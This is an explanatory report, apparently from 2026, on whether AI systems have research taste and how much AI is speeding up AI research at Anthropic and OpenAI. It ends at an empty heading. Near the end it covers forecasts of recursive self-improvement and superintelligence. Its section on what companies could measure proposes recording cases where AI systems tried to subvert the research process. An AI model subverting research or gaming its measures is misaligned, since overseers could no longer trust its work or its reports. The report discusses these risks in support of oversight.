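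The two tests differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. *TastyBench* removed the findings from its summaries and compared papers on one narrow topic, all of which had at least 20 citations. Tong and colleagues used titles and abstracts, which often include the findings, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in citations. In one example, their model correctly chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data, on the grounds that algorithms would stay useful for longer. That is a sensible way to predict citations, but it doesn't require knowing whether an experiment will work.

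Tong and colleagues also used their trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. This partly answers Paleka's point that feedback on research ideas is too sparse for training, because papers collect citations without anyone being paid to grade them. But a model trained on citations might learn to recognize what is fashionable and never learn to value an idea that the field ignores for ten years.

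An AI research agent can propose more experiments than it can run, so it has to choose among them. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, gave an agent a second model to choose among 15 proposals at each step. The second model compares the proposals in a knockout tournament, and the agent fully runs only the winner. One version of this model only reasons about the plans, the code and earlier results, while another first runs small pilot experiments lasting up to five minutes.

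They tested this on 20 machine-learning tasks with 24 hours of computing each, using a scale on which 1 is the best published result. The agent scored 0.684 when it chose among its proposals at random. Choosing by reasoning raised the score to 0.711, and choosing with pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. Both methods matched the final score of random choice in about 15 hours, so choosing well helped roughly as much as having 1.6 times the computing. These scores directly measure whether the chosen experiments worked, which citations do not.

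Pilot experiments also helped in a separate test on pairs of proposals from earlier runs. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the more successful proposal 65 to 67% of the time by reasoning alone, where chance would give 50%. Accuracy was 79% with five minutes of pilot experiments and 84% with four hours. A researcher who is unsure which idea is better may do well to spend less time thinking and run a small test. But the agents in the shadow evaluations rejected good ideas because they trusted small tests too much.

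Foster and colleagues also calculated that the agent would reach 0.748 with nearly perfect choices. This assumes it could try all 15 proposals at each step and keep the one that scored best on its validation data, with only the winner counting toward the time limit. The pilot version already closes about 70% of the gap between random choice and that result. Better selection can't add much more unless the agent also proposes better experiments, at least with the modest open model and single scaffold in this study.

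### Agreeing with experts

Many research decisions can't be checked against a later score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tests whether models agree with experienced researchers about proposals in AI safety. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in answer to questions such as why defenses pass their tests and then fail in use. In each of the test's 92 pairs, the model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

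Clear preferences were hard to find. At first, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals made the same choice only 53% of the time, which is about chance. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and kept only the choices they were highly confident in, which raised agreement to 68%. Keeping only pairs with a large difference in scores raised it to an estimated 77%. Some of the early disagreement came from misread proposals, and some was about whether a technique would work.

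The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance, although Opus 5 had at least matched the best experts in TasteVal. A model can apparently be very good at improving a score through experiments without being able to tell which proposal experts would prefer.

Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Changing the order of the two proposals shifted a model's estimate by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared one. The researchers also had the advantage of being able to discuss and revise their judgments. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain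 by about ten points in either direction.

The bigger limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes be right. TasteVal avoids this problem by running the experiments, which is possible only because its tasks can be scored quickly.

### Better designs, but not better questions

One comparison comes from political economy, where research can rarely be scored quickly. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Their test, SnyderBench, compares the proposals with shortened versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist. PhD candidates and AI graders saw one AI proposal and one shortened paper, without knowing the source of either. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which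 study would teach us more about something important.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. From January 2026, almost all the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic beat Snyder on design. Earlier models had often compared states that adopted a policy with states that did not, which makes it hard to tell whether the policy caused the difference. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which circumstances expose similar groups to different conditions, much as an experimenter would. But the graders mostly did not think the models asked better questions, and often considered their questions much less valuable.

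The test probably favors the models on design. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, while the models could draw on what the field has learned since. The models had also seen summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good work. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, and a design that looks convincing on paper may fail because the data turn out to be poor.

The result on questions is also hard to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a political science question may not be a stable enough target for AI, and that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. AI research has a somewhat firmer standard, since an idea may eventually make models better. Until that evidence arrives, though, experts may disagree as much as these graders did.

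### Comparing AI ideas with human ideas

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites controlled studies from 2025, including two by Chenglei Si and others, in which people rated AI ideas close or equal to experts' ideas on novelty and feasibility. Si's group then had researchers carry out ideas of both kinds, and the ratings of the AI ideas fell more than those of the experts' ideas after the results were known.

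Judging ideas one at a time also hides how similar they are. *Measuring the Gap* compares the problems and contributions in large sets of ideas that people and models developed from the same earlier papers. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range. A laboratory that asked one model for a thousand ideas might get many that are sensible but alike. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers produced ideas that resembled each other when they weren't given different starting directions.

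*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether models can anticipate what researchers will do next. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using only literature available in 2025, and the test compares these with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at matching the papers' references and 18% at matching their ideas. They often chose the same tasks and general methods as the researchers, but rarely the same specific approach.

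This seems to contradict SnyderBench, where models were better at designing a study than at choosing its question, but it agrees with the reconstruction test by Si, Chu and colleagues, where agents matched the human papers' problems far more often than their methods. The results probably differ because *IdeaTaste* and the reconstruction test reward similarity to human work, while SnyderBench graders judge which design is better. The first two are therefore better evidence that models' ideas differ from people's than that the ideas are worse.

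### What remains of the evidence charge

TasteVal makes it hard to maintain the simplest form of the evidence charge, which is that success on scored tasks shows little besides coding ability. The models it tests write no experiment code, and their scores depend on which experiments they choose and what they learn from them. Foster and colleagues likewise found that better choices led to better results when the same agent did the coding. At least part of research taste can therefore be measured, and on that part the leading models match or exceed the best experts when someone supplies the problem and a reliable score.

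This does not settle the matter, because Claude Opus 4.8 was roughly level with the best human experts in TasteVal but also wrote both of the poorly graded papers in the main shadow evaluations. The studies differ in many ways, including the scaffold and the subject, but two differences seem especially important. First, the model could see in TasteVal whether each submission had improved the score, whereas in the personality project it had to decide for itself what to measure, and it counted cheerful words. Second, TasteVal's rules required every Researcher to use the whole computing budget, so the model did not have to decide when to stop, and the shadow-evaluation agents had stopped far too early.

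Jaffe and Sherburn could measure judgment because they chose problems where success is quick to recognize, and critics object to the same selection in other benchmarks. Their test without a visible score is the best step beyond that, and it would be more informative if it covered all eight tasks and experts worked under the same conditions. Testing how well models choose problems would be much harder. Somebody would have to let models pick research directions, fund the work and wait to see which directions mattered, and the models would probably be obsolete by then.

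## Measurements inside AI companies

An AI company can directly measure whether its research is speeding up. This measurement reflects the work that benchmarks leave out, such as choosing problems and coordinating hundreds of people, because that work also affects how quickly the company's models improve. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on their own work, and Anthropic opened many of its records to METR.

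### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published the findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff numbers, training compute, forecasts for a future model, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team did not ask to try those models. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of Claude, mostly for data analysis.

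Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, based on the best fit to all the results, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

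That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A point on the index may also represent more improvement at one end of the scale than at the other, depending on how many tasks are at each level of difficulty. Under other assumptions about this, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when the team included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

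Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9, and made a lasting change in pace look more likely. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it, which put it on the same timeline as the public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

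The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a doubling. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company considered its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said that a value above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, though an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to confirm this or rule it out.

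### What caused the acceleration

Companies improve their models partly by using more computing power for training, so growth in training compute could also explain the acceleration. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so it would have to have grown faster afterward. The METR team had Anthropic's figures for training compute in each area and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

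The team guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

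In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation, that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. Each company's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast just once, OpenAI's in mid-to-late 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. OpenAI's change came around the time it introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody credited that change to coding agents, which were still weak.

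METR's view of late 2025 is compatible with this, but its estimate for October 2026 is harder to reconcile. If a new training method caused the initial speed-up and the trend has been roughly straight since, the method's benefit would have had to shrink at about the same time as AI's share grew to 80%. That is possible, but the public scores can't show whether it happened.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's figure gives AI too much credit for another reason. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on research labor $L$ and computing for research $C$:

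$$\text{progress}\propto L^{0.55}\times C^{0.45}$$

If AI doubles the amount of research labor and computing stays the same, progress becomes $2^{0.55}\approx 1.46$ times as fast. If the company also doubles its computing, progress doubles. AI alone accounts for 46 percentage points of that 100% gain, and Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. Tadepalli's argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, not on data about its experiments. If the company bought the extra chips because of AI, AI would still be an indirect cause of the gain from them. The distinction between AI's direct contribution and that of added computing matters more for policy, since limiting research computing would slow progress more if Tadepalli is right.

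### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

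Of the redacted material, the analysis of bottlenecks would help most in assessing the objection about bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot see which bottlenecks METR considered. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much."

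METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. It acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Faster progress or faster scores

Critics of benchmark evidence can make the same objection to AECI. The benchmarks it combines consist largely of well-specified tasks, so it may show only that Anthropic is getting faster at improving performance on tasks that a program can score. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarizes the finding without this qualification, as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Coding agents might widen the gap between scores and broader ability if they are especially good at producing scorable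 tasks for training new models.

A strong reply to the objection that AI helps only with work that doesn't matter is that real research produced the acceleration, whatever Anthropic used to measure it. In RE-Bench or the NanoGPT speedrun, an agent's success on a task is supposed to show that it could help a laboratory. METR instead examined how quickly models were improving at a laboratory that already uses agents. Anthropic's staff still had to choose what to try, wait for experiments and agree on a plan, but the pace of improvement roughly doubled anyway. If AI caused most of that increase, it is helping with work that matters, at least for the abilities in the index.

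This is a weaker answer to the charge about evidence, because AI mostly helped researchers who were still making the decisions. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although staff saw "signs of life." Paleka argued in 2025 that AI could speed up a laboratory in this way while being bad at research on its own.

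A measure that does not depend on a choice of tasks would help with the objection about scores. In November OpenAI published one, the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI tested every model on the same text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and since February it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

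Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Extra training on scorable tasks therefore can't explain OpenAI's result. But larger training runs also reduce the loss, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute only at Anthropic. A sevenfold change in how fast the loss falls also does not mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast. The result does suggest that the recent acceleration is not limited to one company or to benchmark scores.

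### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published two posts about its own research in the autumn. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, a person chooses the task. OpenAI added that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and that overall progress would probably not increase as fast as its measures of coding and experiments.

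Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher's agents cost more than $600 a day in computing. At the 90th percentile the cost was $7,000 a day, because a few people ran many agents while most used them sparingly. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Some teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now solved most of them.

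Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the 3.1 figure counts how long agents run. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless idea adds a full workday.

In November OpenAI added a measure of success, the share of tasks that agents finish without human help. Agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. The tasks come from real research, so the figure is more relevant than a benchmark score. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what agents can do.

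The effect could be large because success depends on the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, the running of a finished model. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, the same agents would finish 36% of tasks when checks made up a fifth of the total and 68% when they made up four fifths. A change in the mix of tasks could also hide progress, since researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks. Repeating a fixed sample of tasks from March on each new model would separate changes in the agents' ability from changes in the tasks they are given.

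The failures also count against the view that AI has mastered engineering and lacks only research taste. The people interviewed in 2024 expected AI to automate coding first, and it probably has, but agents still failed three times out of four on some of OpenAI's most difficult code.

The November post groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code changed, research experiments, and OpenAI's own version of the ECI. Only the last measures how good the resulting models are, and like AECI, it combines benchmark scores.

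### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI leads, which is closer to what critics ask about. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate. In ResearchArena, AI reviewers rated AI-written papers higher than people did, so a check by human raters would be valuable. Such errors may affect the estimated level more than the trend, although newer models might rate more generously, which would distort the trend too. The estimate also does not measure how much the work mattered, since Claude could lead a quarter of all projects but none of the few that determine the next model.

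Even taken at face value, 26% is too small a share to explain a doubling. If that work took no time and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of $1/0.74\approx 1.35$. The calculation is rough, because Claude may lead projects that nobody would otherwise have started, but it suggests that AI's largest contribution in August was still help with work that people led.

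Anthropic also reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest, least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. The figure covers only coding, and nobody has audited it. But if progress mostly affected clearly specified work, as critics argue, one would expect much slower improvement on these tasks.

### Why measures of activity exceed progress

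The companies' figures for different aspects of AI assistance vary widely.

| Figure | What it measures | Why research may speed up less |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | How much faster Anthropic staff felt at their own work, in informal Slack polls in October 2026 | People judge their own speed poorly, and projects still have to wait for training runs |
| 8 times | Code merged per Anthropic contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021–2024 | The code may be longer or less useful |
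| 4 times | The median output gain that Anthropic staff reported in March 2026 | Staff may interpret the question differently |
| 3.1 | Agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI in August 2026 | It counts running time, including failures |
| 1.9 times | Growth in AECI since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | It covers mostly well-specified tasks |

Experiment counts have a similar problem. Researchers run an experiment that takes two days to code only if they think it is worth two days. If coding takes ten minutes, they also run experiments they would otherwise have skipped. These may still be worthwhile, but on average they are probably less valuable than the ones researchers would have run anyway.

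Anthropic acknowledges that its eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), in a METR note with which some colleagues disagree, tries to work out what the rise implies. Suppose researchers spend a share $\beta$ of their time coding, and their code output rises by a factor $M$ while AI gives no help with anything else. In a standard economic model, their total output then rises by

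$$U=M^{\beta}$$

With half of researchers' time spent on coding, this gives $8^{0.5}\approx 2.8$. The result hardly changes with how easily code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers shift their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding far more than eight times faster for total code to rise eightfold. That speedup frees a lot of time for everything else. Researchers spend more time coding if code replaces other work well, so a smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount of code.

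The same reasoning rules out a strict bottleneck within a researcher's job. If every piece of research needed fixed amounts of code and other work, and coding took half of researchers' time, instant coding would let them finish twice as much research, which would need only twice as much code. They would not produce eight times as much code unless much of the extra code were useless.

That last possibility makes the estimate uncertain. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same amount, Kwa's estimate falls to about two. Researchers may also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Some may write more code because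 coding has become more fun.

Making researchers faster speeds up a company's overall research and development by a smaller factor, because experiments also need chips. Using Greenblatt's formula and holding computing power fixed, Kwa converts an uplift of 2.8 for researchers into 1.8 for research and development overall. This is close to METR's later estimate of about two, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring because the calculation depends on several rough assumptions.

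### Self-reported and measured uplift

The best-known evidence against self-reports comes from the same METR trial, conducted in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on tasks for which METR randomly allowed or forbade AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

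The slowdown in the trial is out of date because models have improved enormously since then. Kwa also attributes part of it to the developers' inexperience with AI. In a later METR survey, engineers and researchers reported an average uplift of a factor of about two. If they overestimated by the same factor as the developers in the trial, the true uplift would be about 1.3, but there is no particular reason to expect the same error.

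METR could not resolve the question with another trial because too many developers now preferred to work with AI. This preference is some evidence that AI helps. But it also makes randomized trials harder to run as AI becomes more useful, which leaves surveys as the main source of evidence when reliable measurements matter most.

Anthropic has relied on such surveys in its safety reports. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey in the company's February report provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the wording of the questions, the lack of detailed answer choices and the known difficulty of getting accurate estimates. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of other evidence that had since appeared.

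The meaning of the fourfold gain that staff reported in March depends on how they understood the question. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt takes it to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if every technical employee could work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Greenblatt considers a gain that large very unlikely. An employee who writes four times as much code might answer "four" without believing that their work as a whole is four times as fast. In April, Anthropic stated that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace, and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgment.

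### What companies could measure

Chan and colleagues propose using several metrics together because none tracks automation reliably alone. Some would help answer questions that METR's assessment left open. Researcher headcount records would help test whether hiring explains the acceleration, and data on the distribution of computing power would show whether Tadepalli is right about experiments. Records of how researchers spend their time would improve estimates like Kwa's. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking capital's share of research spending, which would rise as companies spent more on chips and less on staff.

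Another metric is how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions. Agents may write all of a company's code while its staff still choose every research direction. If agents began deciding which training runs to fund, their judgment would affect the company's progress, regardless of their scores on tests of research taste.

Several of the metrics concern oversight. Companies could record cases in which AI systems tried to subvert the research process, list what their agents have permission to do, and recheck AI-written work to count the defects human reviewers missed. They could also compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. Faster progress would be more dangerous if reviewers were also missing more defects.

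Companies will not publish all of this, as Anthropic's redactions show. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps release only totals for the whole industry. Outside groups could estimate headcount and computing from public sources and design better staff surveys.

OpenAI's November post already covers researchers' time and the cost of agents relative to human labor. Chan and colleagues think companies can also track the distribution of computing power relatively easily. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

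## What this does to takeoff forecasts

Forecasters shortened several well-known forecasts within a week in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Until then, they had worked mostly from test results and surveys. They use test results to estimate when AI could do all of a company's coding, how quickly it might then learn to choose experiments, and how fast its overall abilities are rising. If hard, scored tasks are poor evidence of research ability, all of these estimates could be wrong, but some errors would matter much more than others.

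Forecasters already discount such results to some extent. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) predicts faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, but estimates that the tasks AI can complete nine times out of ten are much shorter than the ones it can sometimes complete.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind AI 2027, the scenario that Newman criticized. It introduced its current model, the AI Futures Model, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model simulates a leading AI company and repeats a cycle:

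1. The company's programmers and AI agents together supply a certain amount of coding labor.
2. Coding labor and computing power combine into experiment throughput, the rate at which the company can carry out experiments.
3. Research taste multiplies throughput, because a company with better judgment learns more from each experiment.
4. The resulting research effort makes AI software more efficient, although each gain is harder to find than the last.
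5. Better software and larger training runs produce more capable AI, which brings more coding labor and better taste to the next round.

In simplified form, steps 2 and 3 are

$$X=\left(aC^{\rho}+(1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad R=T\times X$$

where $X$ is experiment throughput, $C$ is computing power for experiments, $L$ is coding labor, $T$ is research taste and $R$ is research effort. The weight $a$ is the importance of computing, and $\rho$ describes how easily labor and computing can replace each other. The more negative $\rho$ is, the worse they do so.

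If $a=0.5$ and $\rho=-1$ (round numbers for illustration) and every input starts at 1, ten times as much coding labor raises throughput to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Throughput can never exceed 2 this way, because the number of chips stays the same. Doubling taste doubles research effort, regardless of the amount of coding labor. In this model, adding more AI that only writes code soon does little to speed up research, so a rapid takeoff depends mostly on taste, which critics say the tests don't measure.

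The model's first milestone is an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff. The second is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which also has the research taste of the best human researcher. A company would rather keep only its SARs than only the world's best human researchers. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is twice as far ahead of the best people as they are of the typical professional.

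The model used time horizons to predict when the first milestone would arrive. The forecasters extended METR's trend, guessing both its shape and how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, assumed that each doubling of the horizon would come more easily than the last, and the model gave 2029. With the same benchmark data but steady doublings, it gave 2034, or 2030 if the doublings continued at the faster recent rate of about four months.

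The forecasters had even less evidence about taste, because no benchmark measured it. They based their estimate of how fast it would improve on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. That estimate largely determines whether the model produces a "taste-only singularity," in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research arrive sooner than the last.

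Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, as in the model's median case in December 2025, the fifth takes about a year. If each instead takes 30% less time, the second takes 4.2 months and the third 2.9, and an infinite number of doublings would fit into 20 months, though physical limits would stop the process before then. Successive doublings became faster in 38% of the simulations.

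Changes to the model can also move the forecast dates by years. The December version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, mainly because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. The previous model had not properly accounted for software gains becoming harder to find. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, corrections like these changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence did.

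### Why the forecasters added uplift and revenue

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wanted a better basis for their forecasts than time horizons. They explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about the shape of the trend. The update therefore added two other ways of forecasting when an Automated Coder will arrive, one based on coding uplift and the other on AI companies' revenue.

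The simplest version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The time remaining is then

$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\text{ months}$$

which points to May 2028. The current uplift matters less than one might expect. Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04, or almost no help, and starting there delays the date only until the spring of 2030. Doubling every ten months would delay it by nearly as much.

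The evidence for the growth rate is weak, though. In surveys of Anthropic staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the extra speed doubled every two months. The first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so they are not strictly comparable. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that doubling took longer.

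For the revenue method, the AI Futures Project fitted a curve to past data, in which revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group then guessed how much a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder. Revenue is good evidence that AI's output is useful, since customers pay for it, but poor evidence of whether AI can invent things. The method also still needs a benchmark index to project revenue.

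The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking. But the same people guessed the inputs to all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously biased toward confirming its existing views. The forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder also differed: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

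### When AI research could sustain itself

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth give a simpler condition for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without any more chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, they compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has had to grow to sustain that improvement. They use the number of human researchers as a rough measure of effort. The condition is

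$$r=\frac{\text{growth rate of software}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}>1$$

Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run about twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. If $r=1.5$, doubling the research effort makes software about 2.8 times as efficient, which supports more than twice as many researchers, so the next round goes faster. If $r=0.5$, doubling the effort makes software only about 1.4 times as efficient, and the process slows down.

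Davidson and Eth conclude that $r$ is probably above 1, and that the first systems that can fully automate AI development might produce much better ones within months. The growth rates come from the history of human research, so an AI's success on hard tasks is relevant only to when full automation arrives, not to whether $r$ is above 1.

The historical value of $r$ may be too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. Past researchers had more chips every year, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of the largest gains appeared only in bigger models. Forethought treats a fixed supply of computing power as one of the major obstacles to an intelligence explosion.

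### What TasteVal would change

TasteVal gave forecasters their first direct measurement of experimental taste. In August, its early results led Lifland to raise his estimates of how fast taste would improve and how much the best researchers' taste exceeds the typical researcher's.

The effect on a forecast depends heavily on which TasteVal trend one uses. The compute multiplier has recently doubled every 3.0 months, which would mean 16-fold growth in a year. The final score has doubled every 14.6 months, which is about 1.8-fold growth in a year. The confidence interval for the compute multiplier's doubling time is also wide, at 1.7 to 5.0 months, which corresponds to annual growth between about 5-fold and 130-fold.

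The compute multiplier fits the AI Futures Model better, since taste in that model multiplies the value of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore put their estimate into Kokotajlo's August version of the model and ran 10,000 simulations.

| | Kokotajlo's estimate | TasteVal's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points for taste to double | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
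| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

They warn that these results are naive extrapolations, not forecasts. For the substitution to be valid, taste has to improve as fast in leading companies' research as it does on eight tasks with one GPU and quick scoring. The skills TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, have to improve at the same rate. The critics argue that we can't assume this.

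TasteVal's estimated rate is also imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original guess of about 8. Substituting a rate near the top of that interval would leave the forecast roughly unchanged.

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their result to a model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI can sustain faster software progress by itself only if each extra ECI point raises research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated only about 9% from reported uplift. Adding TasteVal's measure of taste makes the faster progress self-sustaining across most of the range they consider plausible, provided that AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers.

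The result is much weaker if research still needs people. If they receive a third of research spending, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and it doesn't sustain itself at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A modest amount of work that still needs human judgment could therefore prevent an explosion, at least in this model.

### The November update

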